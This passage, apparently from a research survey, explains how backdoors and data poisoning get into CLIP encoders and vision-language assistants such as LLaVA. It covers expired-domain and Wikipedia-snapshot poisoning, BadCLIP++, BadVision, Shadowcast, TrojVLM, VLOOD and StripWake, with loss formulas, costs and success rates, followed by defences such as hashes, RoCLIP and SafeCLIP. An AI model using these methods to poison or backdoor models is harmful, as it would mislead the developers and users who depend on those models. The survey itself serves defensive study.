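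*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports the one direct test at full scale. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, an open dataset of about 400 million pairs, and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack on a chosen photo succeeded 60% of the time, and over 90% of the time when the aim was to make a chosen image trigger a filter for unsafe pictures. A thousand images is 0.00025% of the dataset, or 2.5 times the share that gave 40% success in the smaller experiment, so the result fits fairly well with the assumption that the share needed stays constant as the dataset grows. However, the result comes from a single trained model and ten target categories, and it doesn't rule out that far fewer images would have worked.

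Neither team planted a backdoor patch at this scale, so a backdoor could plausibly require anywhere from 300 to 40,000 pairs, or a number outside that range. OpenAI also trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, 32 times as many as Carlini and Terzis used, so the model would have to match each poisoned image to its false caption from among many more captions at every step. If a filter removes some of the mismatched pairs, the attacker has to plant extra pairs to make up for the loss.

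### Whether an outsider could plant the data

The large open datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because copying billions of images would be expensive and legally risky. People training a model download the images from those addresses, often years after the list was published. By then, some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale. An attacker who buys one of these domains can serve any image at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and the people who use it see different images.

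In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M were on expired domains. On the day COYO-700M was released, anyone could have gained control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the list. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of either dataset cost at most $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, the number a backdoor would need under the assumption less favourable to the attacker.

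This calculation is too simple, because someone who buys domains controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. To link a patch with basketballs, the attacker needs addresses whose captions already mention basketballs, and only a few of the cheapest 40,000 will. In the full-scale test, Carlini and colleagues set a budget of $1,000 and chose categories that appeared in several captions whose images they could afford to control.

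To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month and at least 29 of Conceptual Captions. In total, they could have poisoned over 800 downloads. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks. One domain in Conceptual Captions had changed hands and now served different images, but these were advertisements. They found no suspicious cases in LAION-400M.

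Attackers can also poison training data through pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use the official copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by going through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the process would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. A malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the permanent copy even if an editor soon reverses it. The researchers estimated that this would work for 6.5% of edits to the English Wikipedia, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. The attack mainly threatens language models, although some image datasets include many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

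After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, published a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can discard any image that differs from the original. The researchers also added this check as an option in the program that made most of the downloads they had logged.

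Honest users who reject every image that fails the hash check would lose much of their data. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing or a new file format. Three large datasets that appeared after the warning came without hashes. A hash also can't help if the image was malicious when the maintainers first found it. An attacker who posts poisoned pages before the crawl can write the captions too, but can't be sure the crawler will collect those pages.

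### Backdoors that survive further training

Developers often train a downloaded CLIP model further on their own data, which can gradually remove a backdoor. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) extended their 2024 BadCLIP attack to try to prevent this. They further trained OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which were poisoned to make the model classify images containing the backdoor trigger as bananas. This 0.3% poisoning rate is 30 times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked half the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about poisoning CLIP's original training.

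A checkerboard means nothing to CLIP at first, and training has to create the link with the target from scratch. Liang and colleagues instead design the patch so that an unpoisoned CLIP already finds it a little banana-like. If $f$ is the public image encoder and $\delta$ the patch, they look for the patch that minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i}\big\|f(x_i\oplus\delta)-\bar v\big\|^2+\lambda_2\max\big(\|\bar v-v^*\|^2-m,\,0\big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\cos\big(f(x_i\oplus\delta),\,t_i\big)$$

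Here $x_i\oplus\delta$ is photo $i$ with the patch, $\bar v$ is the average vector of the $n$ patched photos, $v^*$ is the average vector of real banana photos, and $t_i$ is the vector of a caption about bananas. The first term gathers the patched photos into a tight cluster, the second moves the cluster to within a margin $m$ of the real bananas, and the third matches it to the captions. Poisoning then needs to change the weights only slightly. Later training on clean data is unlikely to reverse the change, because whatever helps CLIP recognise real bananas also tends to preserve the cluster next to them.

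The patch looks like a QR code, which people are used to seeing in photos. The attack also inserts the banana phrase into each photo's caption instead of replacing it, so that the image and text look less mismatched.

An attacker who only supplies data can do all of this, since the design requires only a public CLIP model. Liang and colleagues' standard settings also add two terms to the training loss, one of which keeps the weights close to their original values. Only someone who runs the training can add these terms, such as an attacker who plans to publish the finished model.

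The table shows how often the poisoned model classified patched images as bananas, before and after further training on clean data. BadNets is the plain-patch method that Carlini and Terzis adapted. CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP are retraining methods meant to remove backdoors, and the section on finding and removing poison covers them.

| Attack | Poisoned model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP | After CleanerCLIP |
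|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96.3% |

The BadCLIP attack survived two kinds of retraining, but the third almost eliminated it, so surviving one method is weak evidence that an attack will survive another. BadCLIP++ survived all three, but those methods predate it, and nobody had adapted them to counter it.

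### Poison in the captions

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improves the captions instead of the images. It assumes an attacker who only supplies data and doesn't know the model's design or whether the crawler will collect the planted pairs.

They point out that a borrowed caption can contain the right word but also describe something else. A caption such as "a boat parked outside a supermarket" (an invented example) would train CLIP to link the photo with supermarkets as well as boats. Their program removes a few words from each caption to isolate the background, then checks how well that background suits the target category. A boat on a calm lake would rank above a boat outside a supermarket. A second program then writes similar captions, which the attacker needs because there are too few real ones. In a collection of 1 million captions, more than half of ImageNet's categories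 had fewer than 30 captions each.

Yao and colleagues gave each of 24 photos 35 false captions and trained a ResNet-50 CLIP on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack worked on 23 of the 24 photos (95.8%), compared with 15 (62.5%) for an earlier method that borrowed existing captions. Three defences reduced the new attack's success to between 64% and 75%. Carlini and Terzis reached 40% with one poisoned pair per million, a far lower rate than the 35 per photo used here, so the 95.8% doesn't mean that large datasets have become easier to poison.

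Yao and colleagues also planted triggers in text. After training, adding the sentence "Please return high-quality results" to any search query put a picture of a boat at the top of the results 98.7% of the time. That could matter to an image search engine, but it wouldn't affect LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. The attack on chosen photos is more relevant to assistants because it has to change the image encoder.

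### Whether poisoned data reaches the assistant

All the results so far come from CLIP matching images with captions. LLaVA instead passes the encoder's patch vectors to a projector trained on clean images. In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) warn that backdoors pass into larger systems that use CLIP as a frozen encoder, but their own tests are classification tasks.

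A partial test is to freeze the poisoned encoder and train a simple classifier on its image vectors, using clean photos. The classifier stands in for the projector. Carlini and Terzis noticed that a backdoor could work when CLIP compared images with captions but fail with such a classifier. In Liang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, the BadNets backdoor's success rate fell from 97.0% to 0.2%. Presumably the patch shifted the vectors in a direction to which the classifier gave little weight. BadCLIP kept a success rate of 76.0% and BadCLIP++ 87.4%, which makes sense because the vectors of their patched photos are close to those of real banana photos.

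The attack doesn't seem to require control over training. In another test, Liang and colleagues made the poisoned pairs with one CLIP model, left out their extra loss terms, and used the pairs on a different CLIP model with a vision transformer. BadCLIP++ still succeeded against a classifier trained on that model's vectors 98.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for BadCLIP and 0.05% for BadNets.

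Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, are more doubtful about attacks through data alone. They poisoned two CLIP encoders with Carlini and Terzis's method and with BadCLIP, then measured how similar the detailed image features of photos containing the trigger were to those of a chosen target picture. The average similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.13 with both methods in one encoder, and from 0.23 to at most 0.27 in the other. They argue that a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, so an attacker who works through captions can't control the details.

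That is a convincing reason to think that poisoned pairs can't make an assistant describe one exact picture. But the attacks only target a category, and a triggered photo might make LLaVA mention a banana without resembling any particular photo of one. The similarity scores don't rule that out, and the classifier results suggest that it could happen with BadCLIP++. Testing this would require putting an encoder poisoned only through its training data into an assistant and having the assistant describe triggered photos.

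### A backdoored encoder inside LLaVA

Liu and Zhang achieved much stronger results with an attacker who controls the training. In their attack, BadVision, the attacker downloads the encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, retrains it, and publishes the result for other developers to build on. The attacker needs only 5,000 ordinary photos, without captions, and a target picture.

The trigger is a faint pattern, within a budget of 8/255, that the attacker can add to any image. BadVision first searches for the pattern that moves photos as close as possible to the target picture in the original encoder, which is the universal perturbation described in the section on commercial assistants. Then it fixes the pattern $\Delta$ and retrains the encoder. If $f_0$ is the original encoder, $f$ the new one and $t$ the target picture, it minimises the average over the photos $x$ of

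$$-\cos\big(f(x+\Delta),f_0(t)\big)-\cos\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f_0(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term makes every triggered photo look like the target to the encoder. The second keeps the vectors for clean photos as they were, much as the FARE defence does. In the third, $\delta$ is another pattern, which the program keeps updating to find noise that might set off the backdoor by accident. The encoder learns to treat that noise as the original encoder would, which also makes the backdoor harder to detect. The whole process took eight hours.

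When LLaVA-1.5-7B used this encoder, its captions for all the triggered photos tested included the main subject of the target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. With the original encoder, the pattern produced such captions for an average of 25% of photos. The table shows how the assistant performed with each encoder.

| Test | Original encoder | Backdoored encoder, clean images | Backdoored encoder, triggered images |
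|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2 accuracy | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% |
| GQA accuracy | 62.3% | 61.7% | 34.4% |
| POPE, hardest version (F1) | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 |

Performance on clean images drops so little that a developer would probably not suspect anything, although a careful comparison with the original might reveal the drop of nearly five points on captions. The assistant can recognize less in triggered images than its 35% score on VQAv2 suggests, because more than a third of the questions in the two question sets have yes-or-no answers. It scored 54% on those, which is close to guessing, and 14.7% on open questions.

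The assistant's answers stay consistent over a conversation because they all describe the same picture, though it isn't the one the user sees. In one example, Liu and Zhang showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a road scene with vehicles stopped at a red light. With the trigger added, the assistant said that the driver could keep going, and then that it was safe to turn left.

The projector and the language model don't have to learn anything about the trigger for this to work. Let $g$ stand for everything that comes after the encoder. If the encoder gives nearly the same vectors for a triggered photo as for the target picture, then

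$$g\big(f(x+\Delta)\big)\approx g\big(f_0(t)\big)$$

whatever $g$ is, so an assistant that describes the target picture well will also describe triggered photos as the target. The backdoor worked just as well in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, with no further training of the backdoor, even though that version has a different projector and language model.

The same reasoning suggests that LLaVA's two training stages wouldn't remove the backdoor, because the encoder is frozen in both and clean images don't activate the backdoor. Liu and Zhang tested a case where the backdoor is less likely to survive, in which the developer trains the encoder too. After three passes through 30,000 clean photos from Flickr, the attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time.

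The trigger is more fragile than the backdoor. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that images often change as they spread online, which can destroy the trigger pattern. A visible patch like the one in BadCLIP++ should survive these changes better, and Liang and colleagues report a 65% success rate in physical tests. Developers who download CLIP from OpenAI, or check their copy against OpenAI's file, avoid BadVision.

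## Poisoning the examples that teach the assistant to answer

A developer who adapts a finished assistant to one task may use only a few thousand instruction-tuning examples. Fifty planted examples would make up 1.4% of a set of about 3,500, compared with one in 8 million of CLIP's training pairs.

Outsiders often supply these examples. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note that developers commonly get training data through crowdsourcing or by crawling the web. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, training a copy of their model on examples the customer uploads. The customer may have downloaded or bought those examples from someone else, and quite possibly neither the customer nor the company reads them all.

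### Altered photos with correct captions

Shadowcast has no trigger. It affects ordinary users who upload ordinary photos. Suppose the attacker wants an assistant to mistake a car's "check engine" light for the low-fuel light. The attacker takes these steps:

1. Collect photos of both lights.
2. Have LLaVA describe each low-fuel photo, and have a language model rewrite the description so that it clearly mentions the low-fuel light.
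3. Alter each low-fuel photo so that the vision encoder's output for it resembles the output for an engine-light photo.
4. Put the altered photos and their captions into the training data.

If $f$ is the encoder, $x_d$ the low-fuel photo and $x_o$ the engine-light photo, the third step uses PGD to find the image $z$ that solves

$$\min_z\;\|f(z)-f(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-x_d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

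A reviewer sees a photo of a low-fuel light with a matching caption. But the language model receives vectors that resemble those of an engine light, and it learns to respond to them with text about fuel. After training, it responds the same way to unaltered photos of engine lights.

Because LLaVA's encoder is public and stays frozen, the attacker knows which vectors the language model will receive. Xu and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each image took 86 seconds to make on a workstation graphics card, so an attacker could produce 50 in a little over an hour.

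They added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs to 3,500 clean ones and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the mixture. An answer counted as a success if it named the false concept and not the true one. The success rate passed 60% with 30 poisoned pairs. With 50, the assistant identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden over 95% of the time and mistook the engine light for the low-fuel light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard question sets hardly changed, so routine testing wouldn't have revealed the problem.

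Shadowcast can also make the assistant give persuasive but false accounts. In one test, the attacker wanted it to describe junk food as healthy, so the planted examples paired photos of healthy food with captions explaining how nutritious it was. In another, the attacker wanted it to describe video games as good for children's physical health. GPT-3.5 classified whether each answer conveyed the false message, and its labels matched human judgments 99% of the time. People rated the poisoned model's answers as coherent, though slightly less relevant to the photos of junk food. The video-game test is weaker evidence, because LLaVA trained only on clean data already described the games as good for physical health for about half the test images.

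The attacker doesn't need the target's exact encoder. Poisoned images made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA's, generally still worked on LLaVA, though less well. The attack still worked in three of the four tests when the images were compressed as JPEGs before training.

### How an attacker trains a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains the assistant on clean examples $D$ and poisoned examples $\tilde D$, in which the image $\tilde v$ contains a trigger and the answer $\tilde a$ contains the attacker's text. With the notation from the first section, the loss is

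$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\log p(a\mid v,q)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{\tilde D}\log p(\tilde a\mid \tilde v,q)$$

where each log probability is averaged over the tokens of the answer. The first part keeps the assistant's behaviour normal on clean images, and the second teaches it to respond to the trigger. Because each part has its own average, one poisoned example counts as much as nine clean ones at a poison rate of 10%. A developer's ordinary training would normally weight all the examples equally, so only an attacker who runs the training can use this exact formula.

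In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used this loss on BLIP-2, an open assistant, and trained only the adaptor that connects its encoder to its language model. The trigger was a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, less than 0.8% of the image. They inserted a word, a sentence or a web address at a random place in an otherwise correct answer, so a user might see an accurate description that contains the attacker's link.

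Training on sentences with a foreign phrase in the middle can damage the model's language. With the ordinary loss alone, the model sometimes repeated the phrase or produced nonsense such as "eating a spoon". TrojVLM therefore adds a second loss,

$$L_{\text{SP}}=-\operatorname{mean}_i\,\cos(\hat e_i,\,e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the language model's vector for the correct token and $\hat e_i$ is the vector it predicts. Lyu and colleagues apply this to clean and poisoned examples alike. It should make a word with a similar meaning less costly than an unrelated one.

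On Flickr8k, a small photo collection, the target sentence appeared in 97.9% of captions for triggered images. With that sentence removed, the captions had a CIDEr score of 114.3, compared with 113.5 for the unpoisoned model on clean images. Without the extra loss, the score was 108.4 and the success rate was the same, so the extra loss slightly improves the rest of the caption but isn't needed for the backdoor to work.

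Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, considered an attacker who has a finished model but not its training data. They took 3,000 clean pairs from another source and made a poisoned copy of each. Their method, VLOOD, adds three parts to the training:

- A copying loss keeps the model's predictions on clean images close to those of the original model.
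- A meaning loss penalises differences between the predicted and correct token vectors on triggered images.
- A changing weight shifts the emphasis between clean and poisoned examples, depending on which the model is handling worse.

The table shows the effect of each part on Flickr8k. The second column should be near zero, since the target text shouldn't appear without a trigger.

| Training | Target text on clean images | Target text on triggered images | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, triggered |
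|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 | 111.4 |
| With copying loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 | 111.6 |
| With meaning loss | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| With changing weight | 0.0% | 99.9% | 104.0 | 109.7 |
| VLOOD (all three) | 0.0% | 99.9% | 115.0 | 110.7 |

With the ordinary loss, the model produced the attacker's text on most clean images, which a user would notice immediately. The copying loss alone removed the backdoor. The changing weight fixed the problem on clean images but made the captions somewhat worse, and the full method recovered their quality. It's less clear that the meaning loss helps, since the triggered captions scored slightly higher with the ordinary loss than with VLOOD.

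These refinements don't seem necessary for attacking LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the context-shielded backdoor mentioned in the first section, tested both attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B using the ordinary training loss. They poisoned 300 of 6,000 COCO images and trained only the projector. The target text appeared on 99.7% of triggered images for TrojVLM and 100% for VLOOD, and captions for clean images scored about as well as an unpoisoned model's. A plain noise patch linked to a fixed reply also worked every time. Someone who only supplies data could therefore, in principle, plant such a backdoor if the developer doesn't notice the same odd phrase in 300 captions.

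### A backdoor that compression switches on

Running an assistant costs less if the software discards most of the image vectors before or soon after they reach the language model. Toolkits from NVIDIA, Intel and Tencent offer this kind of compression. A developer might test a downloaded model with all 576 vectors and then deploy it with 64.

StripWake, the context-shielded backdoor, exploits the difference between these two settings. Its trigger is a pattern that brightens or darkens colour values by up to 38% in 29 randomly placed patches, which cover about 5% of the image. Compression methods tend to keep vectors that stand out, including the trigger's, and discard the background. In one example, the trigger received 15% of the language model's attention to the image when all the vectors were kept, and 59% when only 64 were.

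The attacker trains the projector on four versions of each poisoned image:

| Image | Vectors | Answer the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | all | correct caption |
| Clean | compressed | correct caption |
| Triggered | all | correct caption |
| Triggered | compressed | "you have been hacked lol" |

When Zhang and colleagues left out the clean compressed version, the model produced the target sentence on ordinary compressed images too. They also vary the compression at random during training, because the attacker doesn't know which method a developer will choose. Another loss keeps the language model's attention on clean images close to an unpoisoned model's, since some compression methods use attention to decide which vectors to keep.

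The experiments used 6,000 COCO images with a poison rate of 5%. Without compression, the trigger worked on 0.26% of test images. Under seven compression methods, it worked on between 93% and nearly 100%, and results on VQAv2 questions were similar. The attack also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B and two Qwen3-VL models. On the smallest of these, Qwen3-VL-4B, its success rate averaged 81% under methods that compress the image before the language model receives it.

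This attacker has to run the training, because an ordinary developer wouldn't train on those four versions. As a precaution, users can test a downloaded model with the same compression it will have in use, but this would reveal the backdoor only if the tests happened to include the trigger or could detect it indirectly.

### Choosing the output after training

The backdoors above require the attacker to choose the target text before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* by teaching the assistant a general rule instead. They pasted a small picture into the top-left corner of a training photo and replaced the photo's caption with a description of the small picture. After many such examples with different small pictures, the assistant learned to describe whatever was in the corner and ignore the rest of the photo.

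To use the backdoor, the attacker writes a caption and finds or generates a matching picture. Pasting it into the corner would be conspicuous, so the attacker looks for a less obvious pattern that affects the encoder in the same way. If $x\oplus t$ is a photo with the small picture in its corner and $x\oplus\delta$ is the same photo with the pattern, the attacker minimises the average over many photos $x$ of

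$$\big\|f(x\oplus\delta)-f(x\oplus t)\big\|_2$$

The pattern can be a faint change within a perturbation budget or a patch that looks meaningless. An attacker can make one in about five minutes using 80 photos, then put it on other images. To make it, the attacker needs access only to a public encoder, not to the poisoned assistant.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 and tested it with small pictures that hadn't appeared in the poisoned data. The table shows how often the answer matched the chosen caption.

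| Trigger in the corner | Poisoned model | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture, visible | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| Meaningless patch | 87.7% | 2.0% |
| Faint pattern, 16/255 | 86.0% | 1.7% |
| Faint pattern, 8/255 | 69.0% | 0.7% |

An unpoisoned model also often described the visible picture, so the first row exaggerates the effect of the poisoning. The other three rows are much better evidence. When the researchers extended TrojVLM to several targets, it succeeded 97.6% of the time on targets from the poisoned data and never on a target absent from that data.

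The two texts counted as a match if their vectors had a similarity of at least 0.6, so the attacker controls the subject of the answer but not its exact words. The faint patterns also work better if the attacker first blurs the corner, but blurring can change colours by more than the stated budget. One hand-picked trigger at 8/255, prepared with 80 photos, succeeded on 92% of new photos with blurring and 42% without.

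This attacker supplies data and leaves the training to the developer, which makes the method more realistic than StripWake. However, the poisoned examples are easy to spot, because each has a visible picture in the corner and a caption that does not describe the main photo. Lin and colleagues leave the problem of hiding these examples to future work.

### From a text trigger to an image trigger

An assistant can also inherit a backdoor from its language model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, studied models in which a word in the user's text triggers the backdoor, and asked whether an image could trigger it too. Suppose the word "OpenAI" makes the model reply "Stupid". In a LLaVA-style assistant, word vectors and image vectors enter the language model in the same row. If $h_i(x)$ is the projected vector for patch $i$ and $e$ is the vector for the trigger word, the attacker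 looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$h_i(x+\delta)\approx e$$

for at least one patch. The language model may then react as if the user had typed the word. The attacker needs the model's weights and must already know the trigger word.

Wang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 open models, pairing each of four behaviours with four kinds of trigger. This produced 208 poisoned models, but they excluded 26 that gave empty or non-English answers or misbehaved without any trigger. In most of the remaining models, inserting the trigger on the image side made the planted behaviour more common. But the researchers seem to have placed the trigger's vectors directly among the image vectors, which is much easier than finding pixels that produce them.

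The researchers searched for actual images on eight poisoned models, using 100 COCO photos per model and up to 500 steps per photo. They found working images for all 100 photos on LLaVA-1.6-13B, 83 on InternVL3-2B, 48 on InternVL3-1B and four on each of two other models. They found none on the remaining three, which included both 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6.

Their comparison method, which computes gradients through the whole model, also failed on both 7-billion-parameter models. But Schlarmann and colleagues' direct attack made the unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B output exact sentences in every attempt at 4/255 with the same number of steps. The models and code differ, but the comparison method was probably weak, and someone who has the weights may not need the backdoor.

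The study is more useful as a warning to developers that checking every image in the instruction data doesn't rule out a backdoor that an image can trigger. The language model may already have had the weakness. Preliminary tests suggested that models that process images through separate cross-attention layers are less vulnerable.

### How realistic the poison rates are

The next table gives the lowest poison rate at which each attack worked well in the published tests.

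| Attack | Clean examples in the training set | Lowest rate that worked well | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 3,500 | 1.4% | some of the data |
| TrojVLM | Flickr8k captions | 5% | data and training |
| VLOOD | 3,000 | 50% | data and training |
| StripWake | about 6,000 | 1% | data and training |

An attacker who publishes a finished model can easily use a high poison rate, but 5% is a lot for someone who only contributes to another party's dataset. For LLaVA-1.5, that contributor would have to plant more than 33,000 of the 665,000 examples. The planted examples would also have to look normal, and of these attacks, only Shadowcast was designed to produce examples that do.

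Few tests have used poison rates below 5%. TrojVLM's success rate barely changed between poison rates of 30% and 5% (99.2% and 97.3%), which suggests that lower rates might work, but Lyu and colleagues didn't try any. StripWake worked reliably with 1% of its images poisoned, or about 60. At 0.5%, it couldn't both stay hidden when all the vectors were present and respond strongly under compression. A simpler backdoor that doesn't have to stay hidden may need fewer examples.

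As with CLIP, it's uncertain whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. If the share matters, Shadowcast would need about 9,500 poisoned examples in LLaVA-1.5's full instruction data to match its results with 50 in a smaller dataset. If the number matters, 50 would still be enough, even though they would make up less than 0.01% of the data. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs but not the size of the clean set, so their results fit either possibility. So far, the evidence for this threat is strongest for small fine-tuning sets.

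These experiments also used much more uniform data than LLaVA-1.5's mixture of ten sources. Shadowcast's clean set contained only detailed image descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for captions and questions. A large, varied dataset could dilute the poison, especially if it contains many correctly labelled examples of the concept under attack. Shadowcast still worked with three differently worded questions per task that hadn't appeared in training, which is some evidence that the effects carry over to new requests.

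Further training on clean data removes many of these backdoors. Zhang and colleagues trained the poisoned projectors for two more passes on 1,000 clean images, then tested them under compression. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero for the plain noise patch, from 99.9% to 4.2% for TrojVLM and from 99.6% to 0.3% for VLOOD. The tested versions of TrojVLM and VLOOD lacked the special losses used in the original attacks, so the originals might be harder to remove. StripWake still worked 67% of the time, and 53% when the clean training also used compressed images.

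In all these cases, the backdoor was in the projector, which the clean training updated. Training only the language model while the projector stays frozen might not remove such a backdoor. Retraining the projector may also do little against a backdoor in the language model, where Shadowcast and the programmable backdoor make at least some of their changes.

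## Finding and removing poison

In the test at the end of the previous section, two more passes through 1,000 clean images almost removed three of the four backdoors from LLaVA's projector. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried nearly the same remedy in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They trained backdoored copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B for two passes on 1,000 clean examples, but a simple patch still triggered the attacker's sentence 98.4% of the time, and TrojVLM still worked 96.1% of the time. The two groups used different poison rates, and the first tested its models under compression. These differences may explain the gap in results.

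A defender therefore can't rely on ordinary clean training. More specialised defences act before, during or after training, or while the assistant is running. Depending on the method, the defender needs the training data, the weights, some clean examples, or access to the model's internal signals as it runs.

### Why defences made for classifiers fail

Many backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers, which learn from labelled photos. A classifier learns the trigger from the poisoned photos and the real categories from the clean ones, almost as two separate tasks. The trigger is easier to learn, so the loss on poisoned photos drops within the first few passes through the training data. The poisoned photos' vectors also form a separate cluster. Older defences look for either the early drop in loss or the separate cluster.

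*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found neither sign in contrastive models trained on images alone. Because these models train without labels, the attacker has to put the trigger on photos that belong to the target category. The model then learns the trigger and the photo's ordinary content together. The content ties the poisoned photos to the target category, and the trigger ties them to one another. As a result, the loss on poisoned photos falls about as fast as the loss on clean ones, and their vectors mix with those of the target category.

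The older defences did badly in these conditions. With 1% of the photos poisoned, one method set aside the 1% that the model learned fastest. It caught 92.8% of the poison in a classifier but only 2.4% in a contrastive model, little better than picking photos at random. A method that looks for separate clusters caught 68% in the classifier and 28% in the contrastive model, and wrongly flagged 2% of clean photos. A third method prunes neurons that clean photos rarely activate. It removed the backdoor from a classifier after pruning about 240 neurons, but in the contrastive models it worked only after pruning almost all of them.

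These were small networks trained without captions. CLIP learns from captioned photos, so an attacker can attach a false caption to any photo, even one outside the target category. The captions also help defenders, and most defences for CLIP's training data rely on checking whether each photo and its caption belong together.

### Swapping captions during training

RoCLIP requires access to the training data and control over training, but no clean examples. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, noticed that early in training, the similarity between a poisoned photo and its false caption grows more slowly than the similarity between clean pairs, so a defence that looks for the examples learned fastest would miss the poisoned ones. Every few passes through the data, RoCLIP replaces each photo's own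 caption with the caption most similar to the photo from a large, changing pool. A photo of a deer with a false caption about trucks will usually get a different caption, perhaps one about deer.

In the original tests, RoCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on chosen photos from 93.75% to 12.5%, and that of backdoors to zero. However, it applies its defense in only some training passes, and the model still trains on the poisoned pairs in the others. The RoCLIP paper argues that an attack needs consistent exposure to succeed, but seven months later the same researchers wrote that a single pass can be enough.

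### SafeCLIP, step by step

That later work, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, introduced SafeCLIP, which tries to keep poisoned pairs out of CLIP's matching loss altogether. It needs the same access as RoCLIP and works like this:

1. For five passes, train the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. A cat photo with a caption about planes moves towards other cat photos, while its caption moves towards other captions about planes.
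2. Train on all the pairs once with CLIP's usual loss, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This loosely connects cat photos to cat captions, but is too gentle to connect the poisoned photo to its caption.
3. Compute the cosine $s_i$ between the photo and caption of each pair, and sort the pairs into a safe set and a risky set.
4. Train on the safe set with CLIP's loss. Keep training on the risky photos and captions too, but separately, as in step 1.
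5. After each pass, compute the cosines again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data.

To sort the pairs in step 3, the program fits two bell curves to the cosines, one centred on a high value and one on a low value. If $N_h$ and $N_l$ are the two curves and $\pi_h$ and $\pi_l$ are the shares of pairs under each, the probability that pair $i$ belongs to the high group is

$$p_i=\frac{\pi_h N_h(s_i)}{\pi_h N_h(s_i)+\pi_l N_l(s_i)}$$

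A pair counts as safe if $p_i$ exceeds 0.9. In a dataset of 1 million pairs, 11.4% passed, and the poison rate fell from 0.05% in the whole dataset to 0.000375% in the safe set.

The table shows results for models trained on that dataset. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the image vectors, which better indicates how useful the encoder would be in an assistant.

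| Training | Attack on chosen photos | Patch backdoor | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, classifier on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.8% | 100% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 9.9% | 24.5% |
| SafeCLIP, 64 passes | 0% | 0% | 12.6% | 28.7% |

By the end of the longest run, 80% of the data was in the safe set and the attacks still failed. SafeCLIP takes about 10% more time per pass than ordinary training.

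The attack on chosen photos used only 16 photos, so the true success rate could be as high as about 17% even though none succeeded. The models are also tiny by current standards, as their ImageNet accuracy shows (OpenAI's CLIP reaches 76.2%). The second step may be hard to get right on a much larger dataset. The share of poisoned pairs that ended up in the safe set was 0.09% with one gentle pass, 6.8% with two, and 12.3% with none.

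### Matching patches with words

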